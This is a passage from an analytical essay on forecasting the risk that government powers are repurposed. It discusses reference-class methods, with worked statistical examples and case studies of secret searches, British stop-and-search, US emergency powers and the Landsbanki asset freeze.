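| Severity | Cases | Grant-years | Chance over ten years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 50 | 1,000 | 39% | 31% to 48% |
| Grave | 1 | 1,250 | 0.8% | 0.02% to 4.4% |

The grave row has more grant-years because the coder keeps watching a power after officials have put it to a trivial new use, since they could still put it to a grave one. The row's range is also far wider in proportion because it depends on a single case. A legislator will learn more from a short description of that case than from the 0.8% figure.

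Readers can then apply their own weights. Trivial cases are about fifty times as likely as grave ones, so someone who thinks a grave case is ten times as bad should worry more about the trivial cases. But someone who thinks it is a thousand times as bad should base the decision almost entirely on the grave row, even though its estimate is uncertain. The researcher should define "grave" before coding begins, because it would be easy to reclassify one borderline case afterwards and double the grave rate or reduce it to zero. The table should include a grave row even if there were no grave cases in the 1,250 grant-years, with an upper limit of about 2.4% over ten years.

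## Choosing a reference class

Every rate describes a group of past powers, and the planned drone office belongs to many groups. It is a licensing office, and officials repurposed the powers of three of the country's ten earlier licensing offices. But drones carry cameras and transmit pictures, so an opponent might compare the new office only with the offices that licensed radio transmitters and printing presses, both of which had their powers repurposed. A supporter might answer that drones are dangerous objects and compare it with the explosives office, which did not. The three rates are 30%, 100% and 0%, and each is correct for its group.

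This is the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the frequencies don't show which one to apply. Counting more licensing offices would make each rate more precise but wouldn't settle which rate fits drones. Defining the class by everything known about the case doesn't help either. The law professor Edward Cheng points out in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009) that a class defined by all of a person's features contains only that person, so there are no other cases to count.

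### Venn, Reichenbach and Hájek

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, but a doctor can't decide from either one whether to send an Englishman with tuberculosis there. The doctor needs the rate among English people who have the disease, which could be almost anything if they are a small part of both groups.

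Hans Reichenbach named the reference class problem and, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), proposed using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For drones, that means starting with all licensing offices and adding features until any further narrowing would leave too few cases. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, James Franklin (2010) accepts this rule but adds that nobody should narrow a class by an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the office's door.

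Even so, the rule often gives no answer. "Reliable" has no natural cut-off, and two classes can overlap without either being narrower. Franklin borrows the example of Jones, a Texan philosopher. If 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and there is no figure for Texan philosophers, the two rates give conflicting estimates of how likely Jones is to be a millionaire. Franklin calls the problem of combining them unsolved, and says that any combination of such conflicting rates is unreliable.

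Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every main interpretation of probability faces a version of the reference class problem, including those that don't define probability as frequency. In the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible outcomes, and the share depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. In the logical interpretation, it depends on which evidence one starts from. If probability is the tendency of a type of set-up to produce a result, the same event belongs to many types, whose tendencies may differ. People who treat probability as personal belief can avoid the problem by accepting any consistent set of beliefs, but then the theory gives a voter no guidance. If they require beliefs to fit known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

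Hájek thinks probabilities are fundamentally conditional. "The chance that officials will repurpose the drone office's powers" is therefore incomplete until someone adds a description such as "given that it is a licensing office." The Beta-binomial estimate for small samples also depends on such a description, because whoever uses it must first decide which grants to count.

### From book sales to tram lines

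Forecasters still have to choose a class, and psychologists and planners have worked out routines for doing so. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American defence research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the case itself, from distributional information, which is evidence about how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely too heavily on singular information. Their remedy later became known as the outside view.

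It has five steps. The forecaster chooses a class whose outcomes are known, estimates their average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes before, and then moves the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

where r is 0 if past impressions had nothing to do with outcomes and 1 if they predicted them perfectly. Say the ten-year risk of repurposing is 45% in the chosen class. A member of parliament reads the drone bill, trusts the minister and puts the risk at 15%. If r is 0.3, her corrected estimate is 45 − 0.3 × 30, or 36%.

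Kahneman and Tversky treated the choice of reference class as a trade-off. To predict a novel's sales, a publisher could use the author's other books, which are the most natural comparison, but the new book's sales may fall outside their range. The class of all hardcover novels has plenty of data but is too varied to be much use for predicting this one's sales. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise, but gave no test for that.

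They also noticed that redefining the quantity can make unlike cases comparable. The costs of developing two different technologies have little in common, but the percentages by which the projects exceed their budgets depend on how realistic planners are in general. Powers can be compared in the same way. Only offices with address lists can provide evidence on whether the drone office will give its list to the army, but nearly any office can provide evidence on whether officials will use a power outside its baseline purpose within ten years. However, the broader question groups conscription with tax debts, so severity needs its own rates.

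A researcher with a sampling frame could estimate the average for the reference class. Estimating r, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, is harder because it requires a record of what legislators predicted about earlier powers. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure for correcting predictions.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes how he made reference class forecasting a practical method for British transport projects. A class needs enough projects for statistical analysis, but they must be similar enough for a fair comparison. Flyvbjerg and the consultants Cowi used statistical tests and other analyses to group projects with similar risks of cost overrun. Their data covered 172 road projects, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridges and tunnels. Some of the groupings might surprise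 an engineer. Motorways share a class with cycle paths, and guided buses count as road projects if they run on wheels and as rail projects if they run on tracks.

The first practical use came in 2004, when the consultants Ove Arup reviewed a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk, for a total of about £320 million. Based on past rail projects, the promoter needed to add 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance, bringing the total to £357 million or £400 million. Official guidance allowed a smaller addition if there was strong evidence of better risk management, but Arup found the case for a reduction weak.

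That last rule would apply well to ministers who say a new office is safer than its predecessors, but the rest of the method transfers less well. A finished railway's final cost can be compared with its budget because both are in pounds. With a power, people can dispute the baseline, and if the power is permanent, there is no end point at which to measure the result. Nobody seems to have taken even 46 powers of one kind and recorded whether each was repurposed.

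Flyvbjerg also notes that choosing a class is harder when precedents are scarce, and that the method has little appeal for people who benefit from a wrong forecast. Cities that compete for national rail money, for example, have good reason to understate costs. Ministers who want a power and opponents who want to stop it have similar reasons to skew the estimate. He proposed having independent bodies review forecasts and penalising misleading ones. For powers, a national auditor or a parliamentary research service could produce the estimate, so that neither side chooses the class alone.

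### Forecasting by analogy

With fewer precedents, people rely on analogies, often just one. When the American environmental regulator approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the closest comparison. Critics said the port had not been operating long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled some 70,000 tonnes of oil.

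Green and Armstrong (2004) tell that story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* and test whether analogies produce better forecasts when experts follow rules for using them. An administrator writes a neutral description of the target case, with a list of possible outcomes, and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how they resemble and differ from the target, scores their similarity from 0 to 10, and matches each case's outcome to one on the list. The administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, which in the test was to take the outcome of the case the expert had scored most similar.

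They tried this on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, disguising any that the experts might have recognised. Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts were right 32% of the time using their unaided judgement and 46% using structured analogies. With structured analogies, accuracy was 38% when an expert supplied one analogy and 56% with two or more. It was 60% when the expert also had direct experience of the closest case, though that figure is based on 23 forecasts. Long experience as a conflict specialist did not improve accuracy.

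The experts also did worse when they overrode their own evidence. In 22 cases they predicted something their analogies did not support, and they were right 25% of the time. The mechanical rule would have been right in 45% of those cases.

The test covered only eight conflicts, and the results varied a lot. Structured analogies were right 92% of the time on the dam conflict, against 50% for unaided experts, but only 57% of the time on the nurses' conflict, against 73%. Overall, even the better method was wrong more than half the time. The researchers also did not assign experts to the methods at random, and those who could think of several analogies may have known more.

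Still, repurposed powers come closest to meeting this method's requirements, because it needs only a few well-understood cases. The danger is selection bias, since an expert who tries to recall powers like the drone office's will probably recall scandals. It would be safer to draw thirty powers at random from a sampling frame and ask the experts to score similarity from the founding documents, with the later history removed.

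The test's rule also picks an outcome, whereas a legislator needs a probability. Suppose an expert gives a similarity score of 8 to a power that was repurposed and 6 to each of two that weren't. The rule predicts repurposing, but weighting each case by its similarity gives a probability of 8/20, or 40%. Green and Armstrong tried several ways of combining all the analogies, including weighted ones, and these methods picked the right outcome 39% or 40% of the time. That score doesn't show how good the probabilities would have been.

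### Comparing classes with data

In court, each side argues for the reference class that helps its case. Cheng gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will want the court to estimate her background risk from women under fifty with no family history of cancer, because their risk is low. The defendant will point out that she smokes and argue for using smokers, whose risk is higher. Neither choice is absurd, so common sense gives a jury little help in deciding between them.

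Cheng's proposal is to treat the choice as what statisticians call model selection. A class that is too narrow resembles a curve that bends to pass through every point on a graph. It fits the noise along with the pattern, and predicts new cases badly. A class that is too broad misses the pattern. Statisticians have formulas that reward fit and penalise complexity, and one that Cheng recommends is the Akaike information criterion:

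AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of rates the researcher estimates and L is the probability of the observed outcomes given those rates. Lower is better. The table applies it to forty invented inspection powers, half in finance and half in health, of which officials repurposed sixteen.

| Grouping | Repurposed | Rates estimated | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 16 of 40 | 1 | 55.8 |
| By subject | Finance 9 of 20, health 7 of 20 | 2 | 57.4 |
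| By outside review | Reviewed 4 of 20, unreviewed 12 of 20 | 2 | 50.9 |
| By both | Reviewed finance 3 of 10, reviewed health 1 of 10, unreviewed finance 6 of 10, unreviewed health 6 of 10 | 4 | 53.6 |

Splitting by subject makes the score worse than not splitting, because the two subjects' rates, 45% and 35%, are too close to justify separate estimates. Splitting by outside review improves the score. Splitting by both review and subject makes it worse again, even though reviewed finance powers were repurposed three times as often as reviewed health powers, because that difference is based on four cases.

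Cheng admits that such formulas can only compare the classes somebody proposes, not find the best possible one. He thinks this is enough for a court, which only has to decide whose class is better. A legislature hearing two rival rates is in a similar position. But the method needs dozens of coded powers with their features recorded, and it is open to abuse, because someone who tries thirty ways of splitting forty powers will probably find one that scores well by luck.

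Franklin prefers to ask directly which features are associated with the outcome. He discusses Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips through a New York airport. The court estimated this from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at that airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector on a bridge, but nobody would have used toll collectors as the reference class, because the job had no plausible connection with how much heroin he carried.

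Franklin's ideal reference class contains the cases that share every relevant feature, with relevance judged from either correlations in the data or prior knowledge. Because so few powers have been coded, a researcher would have to rely mostly on prior knowledge. Franklin wants experts or cross-examination to test such knowledge, and a researcher can make that possible by writing down the reason for including each feature.

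### The class that suits the argument

Professional and amateur forecasters have grown wary of reference classes for the same reason that worries lawyers. In the online discussion *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, one commenter imagines meeting a bear, which belongs both to land mammals, most of which are harmless, and to large predators, most of which are dangerous. The commenter says that, with enough thought, a person could find a plausible reference class to support any conclusion. Forecasters sometimes call an argument in which people trade competing classes "reference class tennis".

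The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, suggested dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the specific method instead. The phrase originally meant forecasting from a class of similar cases, but he found people using it for trend lines, deference to experts, plain intuition and the feeling that an idea was too weird to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and said the original method's good reputation was being "illicitly transferred" to the others. He had no objection to reference classes, but said that an analogy is like a reference class with lower standards, since the sample can be tiny and the resemblance loose.

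People arguing about public powers often appeal to history without making clear what evidence they have. A speaker who says that history shows agencies always expand may be relying on a dataset, three anecdotes or a general impression, and the claim sounds like a base rate in each case. Kokotajlo also rejected the idea that forecasters must rely on the outside view when something has never happened before, arguing the reverse because past cases are most useful when there are many close ones. Distant precedents may be the best available evidence about a new kind of regulator, but the lack of closer ones doesn't make them more reliable.

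Some readers thought he went too far. One reviewer objected that people misuse plenty of good words, and that it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Another kept using the terms because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. A base rate is an example of the first, and Volokh's account of how gun registration could lead to confiscation is an example of the second. A voter can use both, as long as she doesn't present an argument about mechanisms as a measured frequency.

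One better answer to the charge that people shop for reference classes is to choose the classes before looking at the outcomes. Supporters and opponents could each propose two classes in writing, defined by features of the founding laws, and a separate team could then code the outcomes. Green and Armstrong fixed their rule before the test, so their 46% is not the best of several attempts. This works only partly for granted powers, because everyone in the debate already knows what became of the famous ones.

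Another answer is to use several classes. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advises looking at the statistics for more than one class. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. *Multitudinous outside views*, by a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests), also recommends consulting many classes. But agreement is weaker evidence when the classes overlap. For example, the class of licensing offices and the class of licensing offices with inspectors will have similar rates partly because they share many of the same offices.

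The forecaster should then report the whole range, because an average of the classes hides the disagreement and either side can shift it by nominating more classes. For the drone office, a range from 0% to 100% is useless as a forecast, but it shows members of parliament that their underlying disagreement is whether a drone is more like a radio or dynamite.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual one. An auditor who forecasts the fate of three hundred powers can check whether officials repurposed about 30% of the powers given a 30% chance of it, and can repeat the check for groups such as secret powers or new powers. A legislature voting on one office can't check its forecast this way, because it will see only whether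 that one office went beyond its original purpose.

### Partial pooling

Reichenbach's rule forces an all-or-nothing choice between a narrow class with few cases and a broad one with many. Partial pooling allows something in between. It estimates each class's rate from its own cases and from all the classes together:

pooled estimate = (k + w × m) / (n + w)

where k is the number of repurposed powers in the class, n is the number of powers in the class, m is the overall mean and w is the prior weight, meaning how many extra cases the overall mean is worth. In this invented example, officials repurposed 20 of 50 powers, so m is 0.4, and w is 5.

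| Class | Repurposed | Own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| C | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| D | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| E | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For class A, the calculation is (8 + 5 × 0.4) / (10 + 5) = 10/15, or 0.67. For class B, it is (0 + 2) / (5 + 5) = 0.20. Class A's estimate moves a third of the way to the overall mean and class B's moves half the way, because B has fewer cases. Class C's estimate hardly moves, because it has twenty cases. A class with no cases would get 0.40.

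Pooling makes the choice of class matter less. Suppose a new power could reasonably go in either A or B. The raw rates for the two classes differ by 80 percentage points, and the pooled rates differ by 47. The effect is larger for the drone office, where the rival classes are tiny. With an overall mean of 0.3 and the same weight, the rate for the radio and printing offices falls from 100% to 50%, and the rate for the explosives office rises from 0% to 25%. An advocate therefore gains much less by narrowing the class to the two cases that suit her.

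But someone still has to choose between 67% and 20%, and pooling adds more choices. The overall mean depends on which classes are included. If the researcher added a sixth class in which officials had repurposed none of fifty powers, the mean would fall to 0.2, and the estimates for A and B would fall to 60% and 10%, although nothing about A or B had changed.

The estimates also depend on the weight. Using a weight of 5 means assuming that the true rates of different classes typically lie about 20 percentage points from the mean. With a weight of 20, which means assuming that the classes are much more alike, the estimates for A and B would be 53% and 32%. A researcher can estimate the weight from how much the classes differ beyond what chance would produce, but five classes are too few to do this well.

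Pooling also assumes that the researcher had no prior reason to expect one class to differ from the others. If every use of the powers in class B needs a judge's approval, she has good reason to expect less repurposing there, and an estimate of 20% may be too high. She could pool B only with other closely supervised powers, but she would then have to decide which powers are alike.

### What makes two powers alike

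Following Franklin, the features that define a class should be plausibly connected to repurposing. A coder can usually judge the five proposed below from the founding documents, before learning what officials did later.

| Feature | What the coder records | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of power | Whether it lets officials collect, compel, permit, forbid or punish | Officials can copy and reuse records cheaply, but a ban affects only its target |
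| Discretion | Whether the law sets a specific test or leaves officials to judge something like "the public interest" | A vague test can cover a new purpose without a new law |
| Secrecy | Whether the target and the public learn of each use | People can't object to what they don't know about |
| Political value | Whether the power reaches opponents, journalists, donors or the business rivals of friends | The holder has more to gain from misuse |
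| Outside review | Whether someone independent must approve a use or can overturn it | Officials may expect to lose, or to be found out |

Hindsight is most likely to distort the coding of political value. A licence to own a printing press looks politically valuable to anyone who knows that officials took licences from the opposition's printers. The coder should go by whom the law allows officials to reach, not whom they did reach. Discretion and the breadth of the baseline purpose often go together, but they are different, because a law can have one narrow aim and still let officials decide who meets it.

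Secrecy and outside review also affect how many cases of repurposing come to light. If the researcher compares powers that have faced different levels of scrutiny, the one with the higher recorded rate could have the lower true rate.

Even if each of the five features had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and forty powers would leave little more than one for each. The researcher therefore has to estimate the effect of each feature separately and combine them. Suppose officials repurposed 40% of all powers, 60% of secret powers and 20% of licensing powers, and nobody has ever created a secret licensing power. The odds of repurposing are 0.67, 1.5 and 0.25 respectively. If secrecy and licensing are unrelated, both among repurposed powers and among the rest, the odds for a secret licensing power are 1.5 × 0.25 / 0.67 = 0.56, a probability of 36%. As with the Texan philosopher,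 the researcher gets an answer only by assuming something about the missing cases. Secrecy might increase the risk of repurposing far more in a licensing system than elsewhere, for example because refused applicants would be given no reasons that they could challenge.

The table leaves out subject matter, such as health or finance, although most people would sort powers that way. Officials repurpose a power because it is useful for something else, and its usefulness depends mainly on what it lets them do and whether anyone will stop them. The Australian bodies that asked phone companies for customer records ranged from local councils to a veterinary surgeons' board, but many of them probably shared a general power to demand documents. Flyvbjerg's road class similarly groups motorways with cycle paths, which look different but carry much the same risk.

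Subject matter is still worth considering, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and doctors who work in public health have professional rules that tax inspectors don't. Other features would already capture some of this. National security powers are mostly secret and lightly reviewed, so their subject could seem to predict repurposing but might add very little once a coder has recorded secrecy and review. Professional norms are harder to capture in the five features. The coder should therefore record the subject as well, so the researcher can compare the estimates with and without it, as with the forty inspection powers.

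## The record of security and financial powers

A few security powers have unusually full public records. American courts report the secret search warrants they issue, British police counted their terrorism stops, and the Brennan Center listed nearly every statutory power that a national emergency makes available. The record of financial powers is less complete, consisting mostly of single episodes that became known because people objected, plus regular official reviews of one transatlantic agreement.

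As with the surveillance and identity systems, whether a power counts as repurposed often depends on the baseline. The textual baseline is the wording of the law, and the political baseline is what ministers or officials told legislators and the public when they asked for the power.

### Secret searches under the Patriot Act

Police with a search warrant normally have to tell the occupant about the search. Section 213 of the Patriot Act of 2001 lets a judge delay that notice, so investigators can enter an empty home, search it and tell the occupant weeks or months later. If the judge also lets them take evidence, police often make the scene look like a burglary, according to *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014).

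The Bush administration told Congress that investigators needed secret searches to fight terrorism, but the bill allowed them for any federal crime. Critics noticed this before the vote. Jerrold Nadler, whose New York district included the site of the World Trade Center, asked what secret searches in all criminal investigations had to do with terrorism.

Congress later made the courts report how investigators used these warrants. We can calculate an actual secondary-use share from the figures below, which Witmer-Rich compiled from the annual reports.

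| Fiscal year | Warrants granted | For terrorism | Terrorism share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 419 | 6 | 1.4% |
| 2008 | 760 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 2009 | 1,145 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2010 | 2,379 | 21 | 0.9% |
| 2011 | 3,733 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2012 | 5,601 | 34 | 0.6% |
| Total | 14,037 | 81 | 0.6% |

The secondary-use share is 99.4% if the baseline is fighting terrorism and zero if it is the text of the law. About three-quarters of the warrants were for drug investigations.

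Delayed-notice search warrants have continued to be used mostly in drug cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) reports close to 20,000 warrants in fiscal 2020, over 70% of them in drug cases, and fewer than 250 terrorism investigations that used one. By 2023 the number granted had fallen to 16,914, according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*, but drug cases still made up 72%.

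Some published totals of searches are too high because they also count follow-up requests. The digital rights group EFF wrote that only 51 of more than 11,000 "sneak and peek" requests in 2013 concerned terrorism. That total includes requests to further delay notice of searches that a judge had already approved. Including them hardly changes the terrorism share, but it makes the number of searches look much larger than it was.

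Part of the growth may also reflect more judicial control rather than more searches, because investigators used to do some of the things counted in the reports without any warrant. Witmer-Rich points out that the reports combine secret searches of homes with GPS tracking, phone location and email collection. They therefore don't show how many homes the police secretly entered.

The political baseline is also less clear than critics suggest. Officials told Congress that section 213 would fight terrorism and would also set a uniform standard for a practice that courts already allowed. Drug investigators evidently had a use for the power before the attacks of 2001. Two of the leading court cases on the practice concerned suspected methamphetamine production, and in 2000 Congress removed a similar provision from a bill after objections to its methamphetamine sections.

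Officials more plainly broke a different promise, about how often such searches would be used. James Comey, then deputy attorney general, said investigators used them only "when it really, really matters", which is hard to reconcile with thousands of drug warrants a year. Judges refused only 39 of 14,216 requests between 2006 and 2012, and 73 of 16,987 in 2023. The low refusal rate could mean that investigators bring only strong cases, but it is no evidence that judges enforced the promised restraint.

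A coder should therefore enter "not repurposed" for the text and "repurposed" for the anti-terrorism promise, with a note that the promise was mixed. Severity is 2, because a secret search of a home is serious for the person who lives there. Nobody has stopped the practice. In 2009 a Senate committee backed cutting the standard delay from thirty days to seven, but the proposal never became law.

### Stop and search in Britain

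The text of section 44 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 limited the purpose of searches. A senior officer could authorise searches across an area if he or she considered it "expedient" for preventing terrorism. Constables there could then stop anyone without suspicion, but only to look for articles that could be used in connection with terrorism. An authorisation lasted at most 28 days and lapsed after 48 hours unless the home secretary confirmed it.

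The first version of the power was a response to the bombing campaign in and around London between 1992 and 1994, and police seem to have been careful with it. Between February and August 1996 they searched 9,700 people in vehicles and 270 pedestrians in London. Lord Lloyd, a judge who reviewed terrorism law for the government, praised their discretion and recommended making the power permanent. Once the new Act took effect in February 2001, the Metropolitan Police obtained successive 28-day authorisations covering all of London.

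The table combines an answer to Parliament in Hansard (2004), figures that the European Court of Human Rights collected for a case about the power, national totals from Human Rights Watch's *Without Suspicion*, and a Home Office total that the monitoring group Statewatch published.

| Year to April | Recorded stops | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10,186 | England and Wales |
| 2003 | 32,087 | England and Wales |
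| 2005 | 33,177 | England and Wales |
| 2006 | 44,543 | England and Wales |
| 2007 | 37,197 | England and Wales |
| 2008 | 197,306 | United Kingdom |
| 2009 | 269,244 | United Kingdom |
| 2010 | 101,248 | Great Britain |

Human Rights Watch describes an almost sevenfold rise in stops in the two years to April 2009. Part of that rise is due to a change in coverage, because the final year's figure includes 58,522 stops by the British Transport Police, whose stops are left out of the 2007 figure. Among local forces in England and Wales, stops rose a little over fivefold, from 37,197 to 197,344.

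StopWatch's *Terrorism powers factsheet* gives a total of 600,000 stops over the life of the power, none of which led to a conviction for a terrorist offence. The yearly figures above add up to about 725,000 even with a year missing, so the campaign group probably left out some forces. Lord Carlile, the official reviewer of terrorism law, also reported in 2009 that no search had ever led to a terrorism conviction.

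In the year to April 2006, section 44 searches led to 105 arrests in connection with terrorism and 458 for other offences. Four years later they led to 506 arrests, none related to terrorism. MEND's *Home Office releases latest stop search figures* reports 249 arrests in the year to September 2010, two of them terrorism-related. The police were catching terrorists by other means. According to the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2011), 241 people arrested since September 2001 had been convicted of terrorism-related offences by the end of 2010.

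These figures show that the searches found very little, but not that their purpose had changed. An officer who finds cannabis while looking for explosives is still using the power for its intended purpose. Supporters also argued that random checks deter attackers, an effect that conviction figures can't measure.

Lord Carlile's reports are better evidence of repurposing. In 2009 he wrote that the police sometimes used section 44 "to aid non-terrorism policing", which he called unacceptable. He had evidence that officers stopped people who could not realistically have been terrorists, and ample anecdotal evidence that they stopped some people merely to balance the racial statistics. Human Rights Watch gives examples of photographers, railway enthusiasts and children being stopped. Neither Carlile nor Human Rights Watch estimated how many stops had an improper purpose, so the secondary-use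 share is unknown.

Going by the courts' findings, the best-known stops would not count as repurposing. Police searched Kevin Gillan and Pennie Quinton in 2003 while they were on their way to a protest against a London arms fair. They argued that the police were using the power to control the protest, but a county court ruled that the officers had used it properly.

Gillan and Quinton then won at the European Court of Human Rights in January 2010 on a different ground, that the power had too few safeguards against arbitrary use. The legal test, "expedient", meant only helpful, and officers did not have to show that a search was necessary. The home secretary could refuse or shorten an authorisation, but apparently never had. Lord Carlile could criticise authorisations but not cancel them. The judges saw the continuous renewal of authorisations in London as proof that the limits on time and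 area had failed.

Theresa May, then home secretary, suspended section 44 that July. Its replacement requires a senior officer to reasonably suspect that an attack will take place and to judge the searches necessary to prevent it. StopWatch counts only four authorisations under the new test, all after the bombing of a London underground train in 2017. The tighter law does not account for the whole fall in use, because stops were already falling before the court ruled. The Metropolitan Police cut the area covered in 2009, and stops in Great Britain in the last quarter of that year were 71% below the same quarter of 2008.

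On the sheet, section 44 counts as repurposed under both baselines, and its stage is "used". Lord Carlile identified a misuse at a Staffordshire hospital in March 2006, so the first new use came within about five years. Severity is 1 or 2 because most stops were brief, but a street search is compulsory and can be humiliating. In 2010 the government admitted to hundreds and possibly thousands of stops without a valid authorisation. These stops belong in the authorisation field, because an unauthorised search for explosives still has the original purpose.

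### Emergency powers, used and unused

Unlike warrant reports and stop counts, the Brennan Center's 2019 inventory also covers powers that nobody has used. Of its 136 powers, 123 become available when the president declares a national emergency and 13 when Congress does. The Brennan Center found that the president could activate 96 just by signing a declaration.

Presidents had apparently invoked only about 45 of the 136 by 2019, and nobody seems to have classified those 45 by purpose. The cases that critics have identified still allow a rough count.

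The border wall is the clearest example of a repurposed power. In 2019 Congress refused to give Donald Trump the money he wanted for it, so he declared an emergency and used a 1982 law on military construction. The law covers projects that support the armed forces in an emergency requiring their use, and earlier presidents had invoked it for the Gulf War and after the September 11 attacks. Goitein notes that unlawful crossings were near a forty-year low when Trump invoked it, and that he said he "didn't need to do this" but wanted to build faster.

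The border wall was a new purpose under the political baseline. Whether it was also new under the law's text is disputed, because the government argued that a wall would support the soldiers at the border. An appeals court rejected that argument in 2020, but Joe Biden ended the emergency in January 2021, before the Supreme Court had settled the question.

Congress had voted to end the emergency sooner, but Trump vetoed the measure. It was the first time Congress had voted to end an emergency in more than forty years under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Cato Institute gives the votes as 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled that kind of provision unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs the president's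 signature or enough votes to override a veto. A coder should enter the 1983 change as a safeguard rollback for every power on the list, even though no official sought it for this purpose.

Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* lists President Biden's attempt to cancel hundreds of billions of dollars in student debt under pandemic emergency powers as a recent abuse. The law he used let the government waive or modify loan rules so that an emergency would not leave borrowers worse off. The Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2023, ruling that cancellation on that scale went beyond waiving or modifying the rules. Whether the plan also used the law for a new purpose is debatable, since the pandemic did hurt borrowers.

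The 2025 tariffs and the use of the 2001 emergency to relieve a shortage of Air Force pilots bring the total to four powers that a coder could reasonably mark as repurposed under a political baseline. That is 3% of the 136, or 9% of the roughly 45 that presidents had invoked. Both figures are minimums, because a full review would probably find more. Only powers that have been used can have been repurposed, so the maximum share of the 136 as of 2019 was roughly 33%, unless some uses were secret.

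All four cases date from 2017 or later. Over the nine years from 2017 to 2025, the 136 powers were available for about 1,224 grant-years, which gives a hazard of 4 / 1,224, or 0.0033 a year. At that rate, the chance that officials would repurpose a given power within ten years is about 3%, with a 95% range from 1% to 8% if the cases are independent. They probably aren't, because three of the four occurred under Trump. In *Emergency Powers, Real and Imagined*, Goitein (2020) counts seven national emergencies Trump declared before the pandemic, which she calls the first real emergency.

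The rate for older powers may be even lower, but emergencies often stay open for a decade or longer. A short emergency leaves less time for repurposing, though repurposing was the reason for declaring the border-wall emergency, which lasted less than two years.

### From sanctions to tariffs

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 more than any other emergency law. It lets them respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by blocking property and regulating financial dealings, imports and exports. For decades they used it mainly for sanctions, starting with a freeze on Iranian assets during the hostage crisis of 1979. They also used it to keep export controls in force when the law behind them lapsed, a new use that few people objected to.

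In February 2025 Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing drugs and, for the first two, migration. In April he extended tariffs to nearly every country, citing trade deficits. The government collected more than $100 billion before the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against it in February 2026.

The case is harder to code than that result suggests. The government relied on the Act's permission to "regulate" importation. Congress had copied the phrase from an older law, which an appeals court had accepted in 1975 as authority for Richard Nixon's temporary 1971 import surcharge. The Supreme Court held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. It did not decide whether the drugs or the trade deficits were genuine emergencies.

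The ruling was therefore about the instrument. Whether an instrument is authorised is a separate question from whether it is used for the original purpose. Stopping drug smuggling is arguably a response to a foreign threat, so those tariffs might be unlawful without being a repurposing. Trade deficits that had lasted for decades are much harder to call unusual. The coding sheet should record a new instrument in a separate field, and the textual verdict on purpose should be "disputed".

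Under the political baseline, the tariffs count as repurposing. Congress passed the Act to rein in presidents who had stretched earlier emergency powers, and its sponsors did not present it as a tariff law. Severity is 2 because importers lost large sums that many could not easily absorb.

The Supreme Court stopped these tariffs after about a year, but it did not end the policy. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new worldwide tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows only limited, temporary tariffs. The switch supports the earlier assumption that P(B | no A) was well above zero.

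### Freezing an Icelandic bank

In October 2008 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed, and about 300,000 British savers lost access to their money in its online accounts. The British government feared that Iceland would protect its own depositors first. On 8 October the Treasury froze the bank's British assets under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, and for a time the Treasury's website listed Landsbanki alongside al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

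Tens of thousands of furious Icelanders signed a petition stating that they were not terrorists. The text of the Act suggests that this was not repurposing, although the title makes it look like an obvious case. The Act deals with terrorist property in one part, and a separate part lets the Treasury freeze assets if it reasonably believes that a foreign government or resident is likely to act to the detriment of Britain's economy. That separate part replaced a similar economic power from 1964.

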